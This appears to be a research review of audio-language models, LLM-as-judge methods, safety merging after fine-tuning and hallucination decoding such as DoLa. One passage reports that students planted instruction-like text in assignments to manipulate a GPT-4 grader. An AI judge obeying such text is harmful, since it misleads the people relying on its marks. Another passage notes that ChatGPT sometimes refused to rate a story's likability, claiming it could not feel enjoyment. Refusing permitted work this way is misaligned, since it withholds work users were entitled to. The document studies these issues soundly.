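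| Writer of the answers | Perplexity | 48 speech tasks | Sound plus knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same Llama, 8 billion parameters | 1.61 | 66.1% | 61.3% | 91.5% |
| Larger Llama, 70 billion | 2.20 | 69.4% | 67.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 3.54 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 4.85 | 58.2% | 32.3% | 90.9% |

The third column gives scores on questions such as whether the animal in a recording is a mammal, which require recognising the sound and knowing something about what made it. When trained on Qwen's answers, the system began to produce repetitive or meaningless text after the fourth pass through the data. Llama's parameters stayed frozen in all of these runs, so freezing a language model does not by itself prevent a badly trained adapter from degrading its output.

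The larger Llama's answers gave better results than self-written ones on two of the three measures here, so the table doesn't quite support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that self-written answers consistently do better, even against those of larger models. It seems to be enough for the answers to come from a closely related model. Perplexity is also only a rough guide, because Gemma's answers had higher perplexity under Llama than Qwen's did but caused less damage.

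The full DeSTA2.5-Audio model used 7,000 hours of training audio, compared with 510,000 for Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio-Instruct. It scored 93.9% on following instructions, about the same as Llama on its own, while Qwen2-Audio scored 47.1%. Qwen2-Audio was better at simple identification (81.2% against 76.7%) but fell to 49.1% when the question also needed general knowledge, where DeSTA2.5-Audio scored 69.9%. On VoiceBench, a set of spoken questions that can be answered from the words alone, a pipeline in which Whisper transcribes and Llama reads the transcript did slightly better than DeSTA2.5-Audio (77.5 against 74.5).

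### Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2: 180 tasks

SUPERB trains a small network for each task, so it is unsuitable for testing a model that should follow any instruction. Dynamic-SUPERB gives the model a recording and a written instruction, with no training data. In *Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) expanded it from 55 tasks to 180 by asking other researchers for contributions. Between March and July 2024 they received more than 140 proposals, which volunteer editors checked for duplicates and revised with the proposers. The first version had only classification tasks, while the second also has tasks that require numbers or free text as answers, and includes music and everyday sounds.

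No model did well on every task. SALMONN-13B was good at transcribing English and Qwen2-Audio at recognising emotion, but neither strength carried over to related tasks. Some speech models beat specialised music models on music tasks, which suggests that training on varied audio helps.

DeSTA2.5-Audio later scored highest overall of the models Lu and colleagues compared on the benchmark. It beat the pipeline of Whisper and Llama in 14 domains, but its average relative score was only 3.42, with the pipeline set at zero. It did worse than the pipeline at judging audio quality, recognising speech and hearing disorders, and phonetics and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). Lu and colleagues attributed this to gaps in the training data. The weakness in phonetics may have a more basic cause, because the text model contains little information about how words sound.

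### What a text model knows about sound

In *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested what twelve open language models knew about sound without giving them any audio. They wrote AKB-2000, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about sound, music, voices and audio technology, with help from three commercial language models, and two people checked each question. Scores ranged from 45.9% for Llama 2 to 86.4% for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, compared with 25% for guessing.

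The models were weakest on pronunciation. The average on rhyme was 48.7%, and most models failed on questions such as whether "cat" and "hat" rhyme. A model trained only on text learns that "flour" and "flower" have different spellings and meanings, but gets little evidence that they sound alike.

Lu and colleagues then turned eight of the models into audio models with the DeSTA recipe, keeping everything else the same. Scores on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, ranged from 56.4% with Llama 3.1 to 66.6% with Qwen2.5. The Qwen2.5 version matched DeSTA2.5-Audio with a tenth of the training data. This is useful to anyone building such a system because in many published comparisons, researchers change both the language model and the training method, then credit the method.

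They also propose the text tests as an easy way to choose a language model, because text scores correlated with audio scores at 0.71 to 0.82. With only eight models, though, the true correlation behind a measured 0.71 could be anything from about zero to 0.94. Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters had the best score on AKB-2000 but came fifth of the eight on MMAU. The tests are good enough to rule out a weak model, but probably not to choose between two strong ones.

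A third experiment gave the text models descriptions of the recordings written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With these, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 62.0% on MMAR, the harder test, more than two leading open audio models (58.6% and 56.7%). Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that audio encoders lose details that a good description keeps. But part of the advantage comes from Gemini, which scores 74.7% on the same test when it processes the audio itself.

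In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a speaker's emotion affects how often large audio-language models answer harmful requests unsafely.

### STITCH: reasoning while speaking

Text models solve harder problems if they write out their reasoning before they answer. In a spoken conversation, this would cause several seconds of silence. During an internship at Microsoft, Chiang worked on two ways to avoid the wait.

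The first uses the fact that speech takes longer to play than to generate. Suppose that a stretch of speech lasts 2 seconds and takes 0.5 seconds to generate. While one stretch plays, the model needs 0.5 seconds to prepare the next and has 1.5 seconds to spare. At 80 tokens a second, that is enough for 120 tokens of silent reasoning. In general, if the model generates $v$ tokens a second and a stretch lasts $t$ seconds, the reasoning for each stretch can have at most

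$$N_{\text{reason}} \le v\,t - N_{\text{speech}} - N_{\text{text}}$$

tokens, where $N_{\text{speech}}$ and $N_{\text{text}}$ are the speech tokens of a stretch and the text tokens that guide them. Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH*, started from GLM-4-Voice, which uses 26 speech tokens and 13 text tokens for about 2 seconds of sound. That leaves room for 121 reasoning tokens, and they used 100.

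Both versions of STITCH alternate between reasoning and speaking, but STITCH-R starts with a block of reasoning and STITCH-S starts with speech. Chiang and colleagues tested them on five sets of school mathematics problems against a model that never reasons and one that finishes all its reasoning before speaking. The delays in the table are for GSM8K, the hardest set, and include only the time to generate tokens at 80 a second.

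| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on GSM8K | Tokens before first sound | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 63.0% | 35.7% | 39 | 0.5 s |
| All reasoning first | 79.1% | 64.9% | about 399 | 5.0 s |
| STITCH-R | 78.7% | 58.7% | 139 | 1.7 s |
| STITCH-S | 78.0% | 56.7% | 39 | 0.5 s |

STITCH-S scores 15 points higher on average than the model without reasoning, with no extra delay, and human listeners rated the two equally responsive. It can start speaking before it reasons because its opening words usually just restate the question. On GSM8K, it scores about 8 points lower than with full reasoning.

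A little of the gain comes from training on worked solutions, which helped even when the model answered without reasoning. Chiang and colleagues trained one model on examples with and without reasoning, and it scored 67.4% with reasoning switched off and 77.5% with it on. In another test, they replaced STITCH-R's reasoning with that of other models. Better reasoning generally raised its accuracy and reasoning from a very small model lowered it, so the spoken answer depends on the silent text.

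Chiang and colleagues removed training examples in which the reasoning would have outlasted the speech, so STITCH learned to finish reasoning before its speech ends. This limits the method on problems that need a long calculation but only a one-word answer.

### SHANKS: reasoning while the user speaks

*SHANKS* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a model reason while the user is still speaking. A program cuts the user's speech into 4-second pieces, and during each piece the model can generate about 320 tokens of reasoning about the earlier ones. The reasoning is always at least 4 seconds behind the speech, so if the user speaks for less than 4 seconds, the model can't start reasoning before they finish.

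In one test, the model acts as a tutor. It listens to a synthetic voice explain a solution to a mathematics problem, and should interrupt if there is a mistake. SHANKS interrupted 84.8% of the wrong solutions, on average about 5 seconds after the first error. A language model acting as judge considered 63.9% of those interruptions valid, so about 54% of wrong solutions got a justified interruption. A version without reasoning interrupted only 13.8% of the wrong solutions. But SHANKS also interrupted 30.6% of the correct solutions, and about 23% of correct solutions got an unjustified interruption. Chiang and colleagues say they are not recommending that models interrupt people.

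The second test gave more promising results. The user asks for travel arrangements, and the model has to query booking services for flights, hotels or cars. SHANKS completed 56.9% of the necessary queries before the user had finished speaking. But it rarely retried failed queries, and it fulfilled only 35.2% of requests completely, compared with 63.2% for a model that waited for the user to finish.

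Combining the two approaches removed most of this drawback. The model made early queries while listening, kept the ones that worked, and made the rest after the user stopped speaking. It fulfilled 62.3% of requests and generated 117 tokens between the end of the user's speech and its answer, compared with 313 for the waiting model. The real saving could differ, because the count excludes the booking services' response time, and the training and test requests came from the same dataset. SHANKS and STITCH use different parts of a conversation, so one model could do both, but Chiang and colleagues leave that for later work.

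## Language models as judges, safety after fine-tuning, and hallucination

In the SHANKS experiments, a language model decided which interruptions were valid. It served as an LLM judge, a model that scores text or speech in place of a human rater. Chiang and Lee were among the first to test whether language models can do this, and much of their later work examines the errors these judges make.

### Teachers and models with the same instructions

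In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave three English teachers and four language models the same instructions for rating the same 400 short stories. Users of a Reddit writing forum wrote half of the stories, and GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, generated the other half from the same prompts. Every rater scored each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The table shows average scores for the human stories first, then GPT-2's.

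| Quality | Teachers | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.76 / 3.56 | 4.22 / 4.07 | 3.83 / 2.98 |
| Cohesion | 4.29 / 3.19 | 4.54 / 4.26 | 3.55 / 2.48 |
| Likability | 3.78 / 2.59 | 3.99 / 3.84 | 2.44 / 1.59 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.35 / 2.38 | 4.40 / 4.02 | 3.29 / 2.02 |

Both of these OpenAI models rated the human stories higher on all four qualities, as the teachers did. Scores from the two weaker models, T0 and text-curie-001, did not clearly favor either set. The teachers rated the human stories 1.19 points higher, while text-davinci-003 rated them only 0.15 points higher, so its scores show which set is better but not by how much.

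Agreement on individual stories was weaker still. Chiang and Lee measured it with Kendall's τ, which (ignoring ties) is the share of story pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between the teachers and text-davinci-003, τ ranged from 0.12 for the grammar of GPT-2's stories to 0.43 for their relevance, which means they put about 56% and 72% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The teachers also agreed only weakly with one another on grammar.

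Hiring one teacher to rate 200 stories cost $140, and the process lasted over a week, while text-davinci-003 cost less than $5 and took a few hours. Chiang and Lee still recommend using human raters before a system goes into use. They warn that a model can get facts wrong and that safety training can bias its ratings. ChatGPT gave violent or rude stories low marks for likability. It sometimes refused to rate likability on the grounds that it could not feel enjoyment, so they asked again until it gave a number.

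### Asking for reasons

A competing method, G-Eval, prompted the model to output only a score. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, compared this with other prompts, using ChatGPT and two sets of texts that people had already rated. The correlation with human ratings of the coherence of news summaries was 0.34 when ChatGPT could give only a score, 0.56 when it gave a score and then explained it, and 0.64 when it analysed the summary before scoring it. The corresponding figures for whether a chat reply stuck to the supplied facts were 0.36, 0.58 and 0.73.

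The middle figures are odd because a language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the score cannot affect it. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its score picks one that is easier to justify. They didn't test this, and the wording of the request may matter for some other reason. Dropping the "score only" restriction also raised most of the correlations, even though ChatGPT still usually answered with just a number. The study covers one model and two tasks, but its advice to ask for reasons is easy to follow.

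### A judge for 1,028 students

In spring 2024 Lee taught an introductory course on generative AI and used GPT-4 to mark six of the ten assignments. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that students received the marking instructions and enough free access to the GPT-4 marker for about 80 attempts per assignment. They ran it on their own work and handed in whichever result they liked.

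About three quarters of the students found a freely available judge acceptable. Over half had seen it break the required output format, 21.5% had received marks they thought were too low, and 12.2% had received marks they thought were too high. Around 150 complained that the same work got different marks on different runs, and one of them compared this to a slot machine. The course let students keep their best mark, so it rewarded persistence as well as quality.

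About 47% of students also admitted trying to manipulate the judge by putting text in their work that it would treat as instructions. One such submission scored 94 out of a maximum of 10 in all 20 repeat runs. Chiang and colleagues later used GPT-4 to check one assignment's submissions for manipulation. It flagged about 44% of students, roughly the same share that had admitted to it, though similar totals do not prove that it flagged the right students. The researchers did not change any marks because they had not told students about this check. They rewrote the marking instructions to resist attacks, but students reported that the judge in the last assignment was still easy to manipulate.

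Acceptance of machine marking and attempts to manipulate it would probably both be lower in other courses. All the students had agreed to machine marking when they enrolled, the course did not forbid manipulation, and the subject attracted people who knew how such models work. 51% of engineering and computer science students tried to manipulate the marking, compared with 27% of liberal arts students.

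### TRACT: teaching a judge that scores are numbers

Developers usually train a judge to predict the correct score as a token, like any other word. If the correct score is 1, this training penalises a judge equally for leaning towards 2 and for leaning towards 5. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, a project with Google Research, use the expected score instead:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{y=1}^{5} y \; p(y \mid x, s)$$

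Here $x$ is the text with its marking instructions and $s$ is the reasoning that the judge writes first. Suppose that the judge gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the scores 3, 4 and 5. The expected score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2, whereas ordinary decoding would output 4. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,(\hat{y} - y^{*})^2 - \log p(s, y^{*} \mid x)$$

where $y^*$ is the correct score and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the squared error. If $y^*$ is 5, the squared error is 0.64. Move the 0.1 from score 3 to score 1 and the expected score drops to 4.0, so the squared error rises to 1. The second term does not change, because the probability of a 5 is still 0.3. That term on its own is the standard training method.

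Another problem is that the judge trains on reasoning written by GPT-4 but has to rely on its own in use. After a first round of training, the typical error on the training examples was 0.12 points when the judge read GPT-4's reasoning and 0.63 when it read its own. TRACT therefore adds a second stage, in which the first judge writes new reasoning for every example and a fresh copy of the starting model trains on that reasoning paired with the original correct scores. The error was then 0.45 points, whether the resulting judge read the reasoning in its training data or newly generated reasoning.

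On four test sets, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way reached an average correlation of 0.650 with the reference scores, compared with 0.557 for standard training. Both parts matter, since the correlation was 0.556 without the second stage and only 0.521 for self-written reasoning with standard training. But Lukasik's earlier method, which uses the squared error and no reasoning, had already reached 0.623, so the written reasoning adds fairly little accuracy for the extra computation it takes. GPT-4 also supplied the scores in the training data, so the judge learns GPT-4's preferences and errors.

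### True facts in a false biography

Judges of factual accuracy often break a text into single claims and check each one. FActScore, a widely used measure of this kind, is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a case where this fails. Llama 2 wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that gives his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer named Dick Hanley, and the death year is that of an American football figure with the same name. The biography describes a man who never existed, but it scores 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim.

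Their corrected measure, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that fits each group best and checks the whole group against that page alone. Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people share, gave models Wikipedia passages about the name and asked for a biography. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

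| Model | Claims checked singly | Claims checked by person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion parameters | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the old measure but lower on the new one, because it copied sentences from the passages well but was poor at distinguishing the different people they described. An automatic version of the new measure ranked the three models in the same order but gave Llama 86.4%, so it missed some cases where facts about different people were mixed. Neither version detects a false connection between true claims, such as Chiang and Lee's example of a sentence that explains Tokyo's population by the height of Mount Fuji.

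### Restoring safety by averaging

Fine-tuning a model for a new task can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the new training data are harmless. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, a project of the lab with Intel, propose taking a weighted average of the model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning: $\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$. They try values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and keep the one that does best on validation data for the new task, so the method needs no safety data or further training. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on conversations between doctors and patients raised its rate of harmful answers on one set of harmful requests from 0% to 30.06%. Averaging cut this to 0.32%, and the score on the medical task stayed about the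 same (0.574 against 0.571). The benefit was smaller elsewhere and sometimes absent. For Qwen2.5 7B trained to use software tools, the rate of harmful answers on a second set rose from 8.08% after fine-tuning to 9.39% after averaging. Because $\lambda$ is chosen only for performance on the new task, developers still have to check the safety of the merged model. Farn and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters with plain harmful requests, not with prompts designed to get round a refusal, and used an automatic classifier to count harmful answers.

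### DoLa: subtracting what the early layers predict

The best-known work on hallucination by a former student of the lab is *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which Chuang developed at MIT and Microsoft. *DoLa* changes how a trained model picks its next token, without retraining or external documents.

A language model passes its input through $N$ layers, and a last step turns the final layer's output into a probability for every token. Applying the same step to the output of an earlier layer $j$ gives an early prediction $q_j$. Chuang and colleagues cite a 2020 study from Lee's lab for this, among other papers. In LLaMA-7B, predictions of words such as "was" and "the" hardly changed after the middle layers, while predictions of names and dates kept changing almost to the end. Chuang and colleagues took this as a sign that the later layers add factual knowledge. DoLa favours tokens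 whose probability grows from an early layer to the final one.

It first picks the early layer $M$ whose prediction differs most from the final one, and does so afresh for each token. The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ with their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$M = \arg\max_{j} \, \text{JSD}(q_N, q_j), \qquad \text{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}$$

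The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical. In an invented example, the model has to name the capital of Washington State. The final layer gives Seattle 0.45 and Olympia 0.40, so the usual method of choosing the most likely token gives the wrong city. An early layer gives them 0.45 and 0.05. If all other tokens are counted as one, the early layer's divergence from the final layer is 0.127. A later layer that gives 0.45 and 0.35 has a divergence of only 0.003, so DoLa uses the early layer.

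Each token's new score is the logarithm of its final probability divided by its early probability. The standard conversion of scores into probabilities (softmax) takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. The exponential cancels the logarithm, which leaves

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{q_N(x)/q_M(x)}{\sum_{w \in V} q_N(w)/q_M(w)}$$

for the tokens in a permitted set $V$. Seattle's ratio is 0.45/0.45 = 1 and Olympia's is 0.40/0.05 = 8. If no other token is in the set, Olympia's new probability is 8/9, or 0.89.

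The permitted set is necessary because ratios are unreliable for rare tokens. A nonsense word that went from one in a million to one in ten thousand would have a ratio of 100 and beat Olympia easily. DoLa therefore admits only tokens whose final probability is at least a tenth of the highest one:

$$V = \{x : q_N(x) \ge 0.1 \max_w q_N(w)\}$$

In the example, the threshold is 0.045. The rule also protects easy words. If every layer gives "the" a 99% probability, its ratio is only about 1, but it is still chosen because no other token qualifies. The extra steps slowed generation by 1% to 8%.

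### Do the gains hold up?

DoLa's main result is a rise of 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A fine-tuned GPT-3 judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The combined score counts answers that are both. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. Each cell shows the result without DoLa, then with it.

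| Model | True | Informative | Both | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4% → 42.1% | 96.3% → 98.3% | 26.9% → 40.8% | 2.9% → 0.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8% → 48.8% | 93.6% → 94.9% | 32.4% → 44.6% | 6.7% → 2.1% |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5% → 56.4% | 69.0% → 92.4% | 31.7% → 49.1% | 38.1% → 8.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2% → 54.3% | 84.5% → 94.7% | 34.8% → 49.2% | 19.1% → 4.8% |

For the two smaller models, the gain mostly reflects greater truthfulness. LLaMA-33B had the largest gain in the combined score, 17.4 points, because it stopped refusing to answer. It became less truthful overall, contrary to the paper's statement that DoLa consistently raises truthfulness. Out of every 100 questions, it gave about 17 more answers that were true and informative, and about six more that were false. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer.

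Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) point out an error in the multiple-choice results in *Steering off Course*. Chuang and colleagues added up raw log ratios without first converting them into probabilities, which can favour an answer for its length. Correcting the error lowers LLaMA-7B's score with DoLa from 0.64 to 0.52 on the measure of how much probability goes to true answers, still well above the 0.41 without DoLa.

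Newer models gained much less. Da Silva and colleagues tried ten models with several choices of layers and cut-off, and found substantial gains on TruthfulQA only for the first LLaMA and for Pythia, another early model. Llama 3 8B stayed at 0.49, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46. Their explanation is that, in the models they examined, the probabilities of true and false answers are both low in the early layers and rise sharply at the same layer, so comparing with an early layer does little to separate them. They couldn't repeat the open-ended test behind the 12 to 17 points because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 judge. Chiang and Lee had foreseen this drawback of LLM judges in 2023.

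A 2026 comparison by Li, You and colleagues, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping*, does include open-ended tasks. DoLa lowered all nine of Llama 3 8B's scores, by between 0.15 points on school mathematics and 4.5 on questions in a conversation. With the older Llama 2 7B, it raised all four factual scores slightly and lowered the other five. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used default settings, so a careful choice of layers might have helped DoLa. Still, two independent groups found no benefit on Llama 3 8B, so the original gains can't be assumed on a current model without testing.

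*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps DoLa's formula but uses the model's attention to choose the early layer. *DeLTa* (2025) and *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) compare new methods with DoLa on models such as Llama 3.1 8B.

### Checking an answer against its source

DoLa is meant for parametric hallucinations, while two of Chuang's later projects deal with contextual ones, in which an answer contradicts its source. *Lookback Lens* (2024) uses attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. For each attention head (one of many parallel units that compute such weights), it compares the average weight on the document, $A_{\text{doc}}$, with the average weight on the answer so far, $A_{\text{ans}}$:

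$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{doc}}}{A_{\text{doc}} + A_{\text{ans}}}$$

*LEMON* (2026), which adapts the idea to new models, explains that a token is more likely to be a hallucination if the model attends mainly to its own earlier words while producing it. A simple classifier learns from one or two thousand labelled examples which attention heads' ratios matter. It also works on other tasks and, after some conversion, on other models. To reduce errors, the model writes eight versions of each passage and the classifier picks the best, but this doesn't help if all eight are wrong.

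SelfCite (2025) trains a model, without human labels, to cite the sentences that support each of its statements. A program removes the cited sentences and measures how much less likely the model becomes to make the same statement. It also keeps only the cited sentences and checks that the statement remains likely. The model learns to prefer citations that pass both tests, which show that the cited sentences are necessary and sufficient for the statement. This raised citation accuracy by up to 5.3 points on a benchmark of long documents. The training signal comes from hiding part of the input, much as it did in Mockingjay. Because this signal measures what the model relied on, a model that misreads a sentence can still earn a high score for citing it.
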